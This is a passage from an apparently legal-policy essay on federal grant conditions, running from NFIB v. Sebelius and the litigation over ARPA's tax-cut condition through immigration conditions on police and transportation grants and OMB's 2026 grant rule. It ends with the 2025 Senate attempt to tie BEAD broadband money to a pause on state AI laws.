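Lower courts generally follow Roberts's opinion because it rests on narrower grounds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Spending Clause Conditions and the Coronavirus State Fiscal Recovery Fund* explains. Roberts did not set out a formal test. Under the interpretation in the Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), a state must prove both that Congress was using existing money to make the state join a new and independent programme and that the lost money would be a significant part of the state's budget.

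Roberts's treatment of earlier conditions supports this reading. Congress had put all of a state's Medicaid money at risk in many previous amendments, and he suggested that those were valid, so a very large threat is apparently not enough to make a condition invalid. Using existing money to change policy in another field is not enough either. The drinking-age penalty did that, and Roberts accepted it because the sum was small. Poor notice seems to be part of the case for treating a programme as new, and it is unclear whether a state would have to prove it separately.

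The ruling is therefore narrower than its language about guns and robbers might suggest. In *Conditional Spending After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2013), the law professor Eloise Pasachoff argued that commentators who hoped or feared the ruling would undo much of federal regulation were mistaken. She used the conditions on federal education grants as a test.

### Ginsburg's dissent and the remedy

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have upheld the expansion in full. She saw Medicaid as one programme with "a constant aim", to help states pay for poor people's medical care. Congress had amended it more than 50 times, usually to cover more people or services. Changes between 1988 and 1990 alone had added millions of pregnant women and children. Roberts answered that Medicaid had always covered families with dependent children, so those changes only enlarged an existing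 group.

Ginsburg's objection exposes a weakness in the majority's approach. The expansion looks like a new programme if Medicaid's purpose is to care for four kinds of needy people, but like an extension of the existing one if its purpose is to care for the poor. Judges have little guidance in choosing between these descriptions, just as they have little in deciding whether a condition relates to a grant. Ginsburg also warned that states might not gain from limits on conditional grants, because Congress could instead set up purely federal programmes that gave them no role.

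The justices then split over the remedy. Roberts, Breyer and Kagan voted to bar the Secretary from taking existing Medicaid money from states that declined to expand the program, but to leave the rest of the law in place. Ginsburg and Sotomayor accepted this remedy given that the majority had found coercion, making the vote 5–4. The joint dissenters would have struck down the whole Affordable Care Act.

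Expansion thus became optional. A state that refused would forgo the new money but keep its existing Medicaid funding, so the condition now worked much like an incentive grant instead of a threat. The Congressional Budget Office cut its estimate of how many people would gain coverage by 2022 from 17 million to 11 million. Even so, the offer to cover at least 90% of the cost was enough for most states. By 2025, 40 had adopted the expansion, some after years of delay, and ten still refused.

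### The gap between half a percent and 10%

The Court has said that a loss below 0.5% of a state's budget is acceptable and that one above 10% can be coercive, but not how it would treat losses in between. Medicaid grants make up roughly 20% of state revenue. All highway aid makes up roughly 1.6%, so losing it would fall between the Court's two figures. These estimates multiply the federal share of state revenue in fiscal year 2022 by each programme's share of federal grants.

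| Condition | Money at risk | Approximate share of state revenue |
|---|---|---:|
| Seat belts | 2% of highway aid, moved to road safety | 0.03% |
| 0.08% blood-alcohol limit | 6% of highway aid | 0.10% |
| Drinking age of 21 | 8% of highway aid | 0.13% |
| Billboards | 10% of highway aid | 0.16% |
| 55 mph speed limit | All new highway projects | up to 1.6% |
| Medicaid expansion | All federal Medicaid money | 20% |

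These are national averages at recent funding levels. They probably overstate the highway penalties, most of which apply to only some highway programmes. Pandemic aid also made 2022 an unusual year, and some federal grants go to local governments. But the differences are so large that better figures would hardly change the comparison.

Every highway penalty set as a percentage is well below 0.5%. Only the old speed limit condition, which could stop all new projects, falls in the unsettled range. A court today would have to take a claim like Nevada's seriously, although a loss of 1% or 2% is still much closer to the loss in Dole than to the one in the Medicaid case.

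Since highway aid ranks second to Medicaid, no other programme comes near 10% by this measure. To make a threat on that scale, Congress would have to use Medicaid or put many other grants at risk at once.

### Coercion claims since 2012

NFIB is still the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a grant condition as coercive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions*, updated in October 2026, lower courts compare new disputes with Dole and NFIB. They ask whether the condition applies to existing funding and changes the basic nature of the programme, whether a state that refuses it could lose separate grants, and what share of the state's budget is at risk.

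The last question is harder when a city or a public institution sues. Some judges have looked at the share of federal funding the plaintiff could lose, and others at the effect on its overall budget or on the programme concerned. The choice can decide the case, because a city's entire federal policing grant might be less than 1% of its budget. The Ninth Circuit had pointed to this difficulty in Nevada's case.

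Courts have also limited who can argue coercion and which conditions they can challenge. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that a direct restriction on how a state spends federal funds is not coercive, because it only ensures that the money serves the purpose Congress chose. When private nursing homes challenged conditions on Medicare and Medicaid payments, a district court doubted that the coercion doctrine protected private businesses at all. The Eighth Circuit appeared to agree but did not need to decide the question.

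The Supreme Court returned to the idea of consent in Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety (2026). A prisoner sought damages from two state prison officials personally under a religious freedom law that applies to federally funded prisons. The Court rejected the claim because the officials, unlike the state, had not accepted the federal money and its terms. It said the rules on clear notice and coercion both "help ensure real consent exists".

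### The 2021 condition on state tax cuts

The American Rescue Plan Act, which President Biden signed on 11 March 2021, gave state, local and tribal governments almost $220 billion to deal with the economic effects of the pandemic. They could spend it on a wide range of things, but a state could not use it to "directly or indirectly offset a reduction in the net tax revenue" that resulted from a tax cut. If a state did, the Treasury could recover an amount equal to the lost revenue, up to the amount of aid the state had received.

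Congress understandably wanted to keep states from using emergency aid to pay for permanent tax cuts. Federal education grants often similarly require states to spend the federal money in addition to their own, not in place of it.

The word "indirectly" caused the trouble. Suppose a state received $2 billion in aid, spent $300 million of it on health services that it would otherwise have paid for itself, and used the $300 million it saved to cut income tax. No federal money went directly to the tax cut, but the aid made it affordable. On a broad reading, the state would have broken the rule, and the same could be true of almost any state that accepted aid and cut a tax.

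The act also did not specify how to measure a reduction in revenue. If a state cut its tax rates but economic growth raised its revenue by 4%, its revenue would be higher than in the previous year but lower than the old rates would have brought in.

Five days after Biden signed the act, 21 Republican attorneys general wrote to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and called the condition's scope "unclear, but potentially breathtaking". Yellen replied that states could still cut taxes in many ways, as long as they did not use the aid to replace the lost revenue. A Treasury rule later required states to show that they had paid for any tax cut themselves.

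### How the appeals courts ruled

Twenty-one states brought six lawsuits. *Spending Clause Standing*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, traces them through five federal appeals courts.

| Case | Appeals court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona v. Yellen (2022) | Ninth Circuit | Arizona could sue, but the court did not block the condition |
| Missouri v. Yellen (2022) | Eighth Circuit | Missouri could not sue |
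| Ohio v. Yellen (2022) | Sixth Circuit | The case was moot |
| Kentucky v. Yellen (2022) | Sixth Circuit | The condition was too unclear to enforce against Tennessee |
| West Virginia v. Treasury (2023) | Eleventh Circuit | The condition was invalid, in a case brought by 13 states |
| Texas v. Yellen (2024) | Fifth Circuit | The condition was invalid, in a case brought by Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi |

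No appeals court upheld the condition on state tax cuts. Where the federal government won, it did so by arguing that a state could not sue before the Treasury had tried to recover any money. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury, and the Eighth Circuit decided that Missouri lacked it. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that an unconstitutionally vague offer injured a state as soon as Congress made it, because the state could not properly judge whether to accept.

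In West Virginia v. Treasury, a district court barred the Treasury from enforcing the condition, according to Justia's *State of West Virginia, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2023). The Eleventh Circuit agreed that the condition was too ambiguous for states to know what they were accepting. The full court declined to rehear the case, and the Biden administration did not appeal to the Supreme Court. The justices had turned down appeals by Missouri and Ohio, so they never considered the condition. Of the 21 states, 17 won a ruling against it.

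The states had also argued that the condition was coercive. That argument was harder to support with NFIB because the aid was new. A state that turned it down would have given up a large amount of aid but kept the grants it already received.

### Why vague limits on lawmaking are a problem

The clear notice rule comes from Pennhurst, the 1981 case in which the Supreme Court compared a federal grant to a contract. The Court applied the rule strictly in Arlington Central School District v. Murphy (2006). Parents who had won a dispute over special education wanted the school district to pay for their expert. The statute mentioned only lawyers' fees and costs, although members of Congress had written in a report that these included experts' fees. The Court ruled against the parents because a state official deciding whether to take the money would not clearly understand from the statute that districts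 might have to pay for experts. It gave little weight to what members of Congress had intended.

Unlike the drinking-age law, the tax condition did not make clear to legislators what it required of their state. Legislators who were unsure whether a tax cut would count as an indirect offset might drop it even if it was lawful, so the condition could restrain states beyond what Congress had required and the states had agreed to. The risk is greater for a limit on lawmaking than for an ordinary spending rule, because a state can often correct a wrongly charged expense but cannot easily undo a tax cut that people already rely on.

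*Spending Clause Standing* argues that the courts went too far, and that judges should read an unclear condition in a way states could have expected and enforce that reading. If any ambiguity made a condition unenforceable, Congress could hardly offer clean energy grants to states that set "reasonable" limits on emissions. The note adds that the Treasury had challenged only one state's use of the money, in a dispute over school mask rules in Arizona.

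This is a fair criticism of striking down the whole condition. A court could have enforced the ban on direct offsets, which is clear enough. But that ban would have achieved little by itself, because a state can easily spend federal money on one thing and its own money on another. The condition could work only if it also covered indirect offsets, so Congress needed to define them.

The appeals courts disagreed about whether the Treasury could supply the missing definition. The Fifth Circuit held that regulations cannot fix an ambiguity in the statute. The Sixth Circuit said that Congress itself had to be clear in this case because taxation is central to a state's independence. The Eleventh Circuit accepted that an agency may sometimes fill gaps in a condition, but found this one too indefinite for the Treasury to clarify. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In Jackson v. Birmingham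 Board of Education (2005), it relied partly on regulations nearly 30 years old to find that a school board had fair warning of its duties, but the statute in that case predated Pennhurst.

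## Grant conditions written by agencies without Congress

In the tax-cut cases, the Treasury was trying to explain a condition that Congress had written. Since 2017, federal agencies have also written their own conditions, most prominently to make states and cities help with immigration enforcement. The laws that created the grants did not expressly require this help.

Agencies have written grant conditions since at least 1967, when the Department of Transportation issued its motorcycle helmet requirement. The department acted under a statute that required states to meet federal safety standards and set the penalty for noncompliance. In the recent disputes, agencies have had much weaker statutory support.

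An agency can add a condition to a grant only if Congress has given it the power to do so by statute. A condition that Congress could validly have enacted may therefore be unlawful because an agency wrote it. This issue did not come up in Dole or NFIB, where Congress itself had clearly imposed the condition.

### How states challenge these conditions

The most direct argument against a condition written by an agency is that no statute authorized the agency to impose it, which would make it "ultra vires", or beyond the agency's powers. The government usually replies that grant statutes give agencies broad discretion, and that an agency may add reasonable terms where Congress has not forbidden them. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), judges have had to decide what a statute allows without deferring to the agency's reading.

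A state can also sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In State Farm, a case about airbags, the Supreme Court said an agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or ignores an important part of the problem. A win on this ground may be temporary, because an agency with the necessary authority can sometimes adopt the same policy again with better reasons.

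Finally, a state can argue that the condition violates the constitutional limits listed in Dole, such as relatedness and the bar on coercion. Those limits also apply to conditions written by agencies. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in 2019 that putting an "agency middleman" between Congress and the states neither widens nor narrows the spending power.

The government has often answered all three arguments by saying that the state sued in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, claims for money under a contract with the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. The government argues that if a grant agreement is a contract, disputes about it belong there. That court mainly awards money after a loss and generally cannot strike down a policy before it does harm.

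The Supreme Court partly accepted this argument in two emergency orders in 2025. In Department of Education v. California, which concerned teacher-training grants, the majority said the Administrative Procedure Act does not let ordinary federal courts enforce a contractual duty to pay. In National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association, the Court temporarily let the government withhold money for research grants it had cancelled, but refused to suspend the part of the lower court's ruling on the policies behind the cancellations. A state is therefore in a stronger position if it challenges a condition before signing than if it sues over a grant it has already lost.

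### The police grants

In July 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions added three conditions to the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, which gives states and cities about $250 million a year for policing. Recipients had to notify immigration authorities before releasing any non-citizen the authorities had asked about. They also had to let federal agents into their jails to question detainees, and certify that they obeyed a federal law against restricting the sharing of information about people's immigration status.

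Congress distributes the Byrne grant by a formula based on population and violent crime. Cities and states argued that the Justice Department could not deny them a share for a reason Congress had left out of the formula.

The department had no express authority for the conditions, so it pointed to more general provisions. Some required applicants to report information about their programmes, coordinate with affected agencies and comply with "all other applicable Federal laws". Another mentioned an official's power to place special conditions on grants.

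In City of Providence v. Barr (2020), the First Circuit decided that none of this was enough. It read "applicable" laws to mean laws that apply to recipients because they receive the grant, not every federal law that might apply to a city. The court wrote that the federal government "must turn square corners" when it deals with state and local governments. The Third, Seventh and Ninth Circuits also ruled against the department between 2018 and 2020.

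The Second Circuit disagreed in New York v. Department of Justice (2020), a case brought by seven states and New York City. The court thought "all other applicable Federal laws" naturally included the law on sharing immigration information, and that the duty to coordinate with affected agencies covered the conditions on release dates and jail access. The split came largely from different readings of a few words in one statute. None of these courts held that an agency can add whatever terms it likes.

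The First Circuit's reading fits the formula better. If the department could use a general duty to obey the law to make any federal statute a grant condition, the formula would give states and cities little security. The Second Circuit read "all" more literally, and could fairly say that the information-sharing law was addressed to governments like the grant applicants.

The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement. Several appeals were pending when President Biden took office, and the justices dismissed them in March 2021 after his administration and its opponents agreed to end the cases.

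The Justice Department fared better in court with a competitive grant. Its community policing programme helps cities hire officers, and in 2017 it gave extra points to applicants that chose illegal immigration as a focus or promised to cooperate with immigration authorities. Los Angeles sued after failing to win a grant. The Ninth Circuit upheld the scoring by two votes to one in 2019, in the decision that used the phrase "agency middleman". It reasoned that a city could still win a grant without the extra points, and that Congress had given the department considerable freedom to choose among applicants. An agency may therefore be able to favour cooperative applicants for a competitive grant even where it could not require cooperation from recipients of formula money.

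### The Transportation Department's 2025 condition

The second Trump administration tried the same idea with far more money. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, the President told officials to take "any lawful actions" to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with immigration enforcement. Nine days later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ordered his department to favour projects that required local cooperation with immigration enforcement and with "other goals and objectives specified by the President".

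On 24 April, Duffy wrote to all recipients of the department's funding, warning that they could lose it if they failed to cooperate with federal law enforcement. He criticised recipients that had refused to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or had issued driving licences to people in the country illegally.

The department then began requiring cooperation in its grant agreements. The version for railway grants required recipients to help enforce federal law, including by "cooperating with and not impeding" ICE. The condition covered both formula and competitive grants, so a state could lose money for roads, railways or airports because of how its police handled immigration. Under Printz, Congress could not have ordered state officials to do this work.

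Twenty states sued in Rhode Island in May, before signing any agreement that contained the condition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge John McConnell temporarily blocked the condition on 19 June, one day before the deadline for some grant applications that included it. Kentucky and the District of Columbia joined the suit in July.

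### Three grounds for striking it down

McConnell ruled for the states on 4 November 2025 in *Memorandum and Order* (2025). He rejected the government's argument about the Court of Federal Claims because the states objected to a term in future agreements, so there was not yet a contract to sue on. They were not seeking damages or trying to enforce a grant agreement. He added that a claim that an official exceeded a statute or violated the Constitution does not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act.

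The government also argued that the states could not sue until they had signed an agreement and lost money. McConnell disagreed, because the states already had to choose between accepting a condition they thought unlawful and giving up billions of dollars.

The department claimed authority from its general mission, which includes the country's welfare, economic growth and security. It argued that Congress had put few restrictions on how it awarded money, and that uncooperative states made it harder to run safe transport programmes. McConnell thought this reasoning would let the department impose almost any condition. Some transport statutes let the Secretary consider other factors, but only after listing specific ones. Immigration enforcement plainly did not belong on one such list, which covers private investment, past performance and technical merit, and ends with other factors relevant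 to "the successful delivery of the project".

McConnell saw no meaningful difference between this case and the Providence case, which bound him as a judge in the First Circuit. A court that preferred the Second Circuit's approach might still have ruled for the states, because that approach relied on particular phrases in the police-grant statute, and the department would have needed to find similar language in the laws governing dozens of transport programmes.

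The states argued that the condition was arbitrary because the department had not checked whether each grant statute allowed it or explained how much cooperation it wanted. They said the department had also failed to consider states' reliance on the money, police forces' need for immigrants' trust, or a narrower condition. McConnell agreed, mainly because he had already found that Congress did not want the department to consider immigration enforcement when it set these terms. The finding of arbitrariness therefore added little to his ruling on authority, although the other failings also supported that finding.

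The government's main defence on the merits was that the condition only required states to obey existing law, as Duffy had said in a July letter after the first court order. This was hard to reconcile with the text, which required recipients to cooperate with federal officials. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits had both recognised that federal law does not generally require states to help with civil immigration enforcement.

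McConnell could have decided the case without turning to the Constitution, but he also held that the condition violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending. He found no reasonable connection between immigration enforcement and transport projects, and thought the wording was probably too vague to give states clear notice. He said the department had added the condition to coerce states.

The finding on coercion is the least secure part of the ruling. McConnell dealt with all three constitutional points in one paragraph and did not calculate what share of any state's budget was at risk. Even counting transit, rail and airport money along with highway aid, the share would be far below the one in the Medicaid case. The government also argued that the condition applied only to new grants and that states could move other money to fill the gap. But the states said that officials had sometimes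 given them only days to sign, and that the money supported projects already under way.

The argument about relatedness is stronger, because the condition lacked the link to safe travel that the drinking age had in Dole. Duffy's letter claimed that uncooperative states endangered the transport system. But even if some drivers who were in the country illegally were unsafe, a general duty to help ICE would also apply to people who never drove.

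### The abandoned appeal

McConnell struck the condition from all the U.S. Department of Transportation's grant agreements and permanently barred the department from enforcing it against the states that had sued. Two weeks later he confirmed that the order also protected those states' cities, counties and other public bodies. The department told grant recipients about the ruling in an addendum to existing agreements.

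The government appealed on 2 January 2026, but the First Circuit dismissed the appeal on 22 January under its voluntary dismissal rule, so neither it nor the Supreme Court reviewed the ruling. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said the government was "finally acknowledging" that it could not use transport money in this way, according to the construction magazine ENR's *DOJ Abandons Appeal, Cementing Ruling on DOT Grant Conditions*.

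By dropping the appeal, the government accepted defeat in this case but stayed free to defend other conditions elsewhere. The First Circuit had already ruled against a similar condition in the Providence case, so the government had a poor chance of winning there and risked a second unfavourable precedent. ENR described the limits on the department as "settled law", but a district court's ruling does not bind judges in other cases. Bullock expected states to make similar arguments if the AI executive order led officials to withhold broadband money.

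### English-language rules for truck drivers

The same department had a stronger legal basis for withholding truck safety money from California. A federal safety rule requires commercial drivers to know enough English to talk to the public, understand road signs and answer officials' questions. From 2016, the federal government told inspectors not to take drivers off the road for breaking this rule alone. The Trump administration reversed that policy in 2025.

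On 26 August 2025, Duffy announced action against states that were not enforcing the rule (photograph in Dorman 2025, *Judge Rules Trump Admin Illegally Tied Transportation Grants to Immigration Enforcement*). The department said that about 34,000 inspections in California had found at least one violation that summer, but only one had led to a driver being taken off the road for poor English. In October it announced that it would withhold about $40 million from the state. The governor's office replied that California's truck drivers had a much lower rate of fatal crashes than the national average.

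The money came from a programme that Congress created to help states inspect trucks and enforce safety rules. To take part, a state must agree to enforce the federal rules or compatible ones of its own. The department could therefore cite a duty in the grant statute that concerned the work the grant paid for.

California's reply may be a good argument against the English rule, but it does not address the charge that the state failed to enforce it. The state could more usefully dispute the department's figures, its procedure or the amount it withheld, because a statutory condition does not give an agency unlimited power to punish a breach.

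The two disputes were politically similar because the administration connected both with its campaign against illegal immigration, but they were very different legally. In one, the department enforced a safety duty that came with a safety grant, while in the other it put all its funding at risk over a duty that no transport statute contained.

### The government-wide rule proposed in 2026

On 29 May 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), joined by 41 other agencies, proposed new rules for almost all federal grants. The proposal would rewrite the Uniform Guidance, which OMB first published in 2013 to set common requirements on matters such as allowable costs, audits and grant termination.

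OMB's rule (2026) would turn this guidance into a binding regulation. Most agencies now adopt OMB's requirements through their own regulations. Under the rule, OMB could amend the requirements for every participating agency at once, although it would still have to ask for public comment.

Several changes would give political appointees more control over grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that agencies would have to design programmes with goals "aligned with administration policies and priorities". Senior appointees would review applications before an agency made an award. Where applicable, discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

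The proposal would also make it easier to end a grant early. Agencies can already terminate an award that no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities, if the law allows it. Under the new wording, an agency could end an award whenever it decided that this was in its own interest, and could suspend a grant for the same reason. OMB compares this to the government's long-standing power to end purchasing contracts for convenience.

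Suppose a state wins a three-year grant of $30 million and has received $10 million when the agency's priorities change. The agency could try to cancel the remaining $20 million without showing that the state had done anything wrong. The state might then have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government would point out that the state had signed an agreement containing this clause. Even if the agency never used the clause, state officials might avoid policies they thought the agency would dislike.

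The rule would not directly require states to change their laws, and its main provisions on review and termination target discretionary awards, so a state's highway apportionment would remain much safer than a competitive grant. It also repeatedly limits agencies to what the law permits. According to the Congressional Research Service, a programme's own statute overrides any regulation, so OMB could not use this rule to give the Transportation Department a power over immigration that Congress had withheld.

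OMB says its authority comes mainly from a statute that lets it set "financial management policies and requirements" for the executive branch. That phrase clearly covers accounting and audits, but less clearly covers a requirement that grants advance the President's policies. Opponents would probably challenge the rule on this point.

OMB defends the rule partly by arguing that agencies under the Biden administration burdened grant programmes with "ideological terms and conditions" that had little to do with their purpose, especially on diversity, equity and inclusion. It cites BEAD, the federal broadband programme, as an example, saying that it connected nobody to the internet in three years because officials were busy imposing policy requirements.

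States made much the same objection to the immigration condition. The objection is reasonable, since extra requirements can delay projects and raise costs whichever party chooses them. But presidential priorities would still shape grants under the proposal, which would remove some of the previous administration's requirements and give appointees a stronger role in applying the current administration's.

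The proposed rule drew almost half a million public responses, and critics threatened to sue, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). OMB wanted to finish the rule by 1 October, but on 2 August senators from both parties announced a temporary funding deal that would block it, as Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reported.

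The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September. Section 157 bars OMB from issuing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Until then, the existing guidance remains in force, and agencies keep their current powers under it to end grants.

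In mid-November, Congress still had to decide whether to renew the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026). *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an undated campaign page, warned that none of the funding bills then under discussion would renew it. If the block lapses, OMB can issue a final rule, but Congress could still overturn that rule by statute.

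The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), a scientific association that opposes OMB's proposed grants rule, warned in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some agencies were already writing parts of the rule into their own grant policies. The National Science Foundation removed such provisions from its draft after reviewing thousands of comments. AIBS wants Congress to extend section 157, which blocks the rule, and make clear that it also applies to individual agencies.

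## The 2025 attempt to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI laws

In June 2025, Republican senators tried to pass a law tying money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme to a pause on state AI laws. Congress had created the programme in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet service to places without it. The proposal began in the House of Representatives as a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and senators turned it into a grant condition because of the Senate's budget rules. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the condition.

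### How BEAD distributes its money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs BEAD. A formula in the statute divides the money among 56 states and territories, largely according to how many homes and businesses lack adequate service. Congress reserved part of the money for areas where networks are expensive to build. Under the statute (text on CustomsMobile), a state with 3% of the country's unserved locations in those areas gets 3% of the reserved money.

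Weiner (2025), in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband*, reports that allocations ranged from $27 million for the US Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. Weiner, a former chief counsel at NTIA, writes that by the end of 2024 the agency had approved every state's initial proposal and obligated, or legally committed, the full amount. But states could not draw most of it without further approvals. On 9 June 2025 NTIA changed the rules for choosing internet providers, and states had to revise their plans in a hurry. They were therefore still waiting for NTIA's approval while the Senate debated the AI condition.

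### The House ban and the argument about conflicting laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, with some exceptions, including one for laws with criminal penalties. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

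The ban covered much more than chatbots because its definition of an automated decision system included statistical modelling or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Goodman (2025) thought the definition would cover even a city's data-based rules for deciding which buildings to inspect first.

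Supporters wanted to spare companies from following dozens of different state laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two advocates of preemption, argued that costly and conflicting state rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China, as IAPP reported. Some Democrats supported the pause, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis. Meta had told the White House that state rules would raise AI companies' compliance costs, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*.

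This argument is strongest for laws on how developers build and test AI models. A company cannot easily make a separate model for each state, so one large state's rules may in practice govern the whole country. The argument is weaker for laws on particular uses. Illinois, for example, later banned the use of AI in therapy, and a company can obey that law in Illinois without changing what it offers in Ohio. Many differences between state laws are also not true conflicts. A company can usually comply with ten different disclosure laws, though this costs more than complying with one, and the cost falls hardest on small firms.

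### Why the ban became a funding condition

Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority, whereas most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if its budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. Overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process*. The Senate eventually passed the whole bill by 51 votes to 50, far short of the 60 needed for an override.

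The House ban was easy to challenge on these grounds because it would have changed what states could enforce but had little to do with the federal budget. The same section of the bill provided $500 million, but to modernise the federal government's own computer systems, as the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws whether or not anyone spent that money.

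According to the Senate Budget Committee, the Byrd rule allows a provision with no budget effect of its own if it is a "term and condition" of federal spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, used this exception. His committee's version added $500 million to BEAD and made a pause on state AI laws a condition of funding.

Congress used highway money because it could not order states to pass traffic laws, and because the Twenty-first Amendment cast doubt on its power to set a national drinking age. Congress can displace many state AI laws directly, but supporters of the pause used grant money because they lacked 60 votes in the Senate. That difference does not make the condition unconstitutional, but it weakens the comparison with the drinking age, where a grant was the safest legal way for Congress to act.

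### The Senate drafts

The Commerce Committee released its first draft on 5 June. News reports differed on how much money it put at risk. Roll Call (2025) described a condition on the new $500 million. Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025) later said that Cruz had originally proposed blocking states that regulated AI from the whole $42 billion fund.

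The draft then went to the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the chamber's rules. The version she approved called the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025), though it would still last ten years. On 25 June the Senate Commerce Committee published an updated text. The committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* called the scheme an "optional $500 million state AI program" and said it would not affect technology-neutral laws, such as those on consumer protection.

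On 26 June, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the pause might break the rules, despite its earlier approval, and should be rewritten, according to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article by the Center for American Progress. The Senate released another draft the next day.

Cruz also needed votes from his own party. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act to protect recording artists from imitation. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt such laws, as long as the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

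That proviso threatened the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court might well find its burden disproportionate. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal as reasonable and warned that seeking ever more exemptions could end with Congress passing nothing. But critics attacked the new wording at once, and Blackburn's office soon confirmed to Axios (2025) that the agreement was off.

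Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to delete the pause. According to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025), only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

The lopsided vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who liked the policy had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the pause, later attributed the defeat to the way Cruz had to write the provision for reconciliation rather than to near-unanimous opposition to a ban.

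### Was only the new money at risk?

Senators had argued until the end about which broadband money depended on the pause. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* reported that Cruz's committee insisted the condition applied "if-and only if" a state chose to take part of the new $500 million. The new money equaled only 1.2% of the original $42.45 billion, so on this reading a state could refuse it and lose little funding.

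The text of 25 June gave Cruz some support. Subsection (q) imposed the pause on states to which NTIA obligated BEAD money after the bill became law. NTIA had already obligated the original $42.45 billion, so the pause appeared not to apply to a state that took no new money.

Opponents cited several other parts of the same text. Subsection (p) prohibited obligating BEAD money for spending by a state "or any other subgrantee" that did not comply. Subgrantees here are mainly internet providers that states pay to build networks. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, noted that states had not yet committed any money to providers. If each of those future commitments counted as a new obligation, the pause would apply to the original money too. Weiner added that drafters who wanted to cover only the $500 million could have referred to the clause that provided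 it.

The bill also let NTIA "deobligate", or take back, grant funds from a state that broke the pause. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, considered this the clearest threat to the original money, because the power covered funds from any appropriation, no matter when NTIA had awarded them. They concluded that a state accepting any of the new money could lose its entire BEAD allocation if it later broke the pause, even by accident. A state that refused the new money was safer, but if NTIA took back its funds for another reason, such as poor performance, the state could regain them only by accepting the pause.

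Utah, for example, had an allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. If NTIA had divided the new $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Utah's share would have been about $3.7 million. Accepting that money would have put the full $317 million at risk.

Cantwell believed that Utah could lose its money even if it accepted no new funding, because every state would have to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause. A state outside subsection (q) could reasonably certify that it had broken no rule, but NTIA might reject the certification and withhold payment. The state would then have to fight for money it had expected to spend that year.

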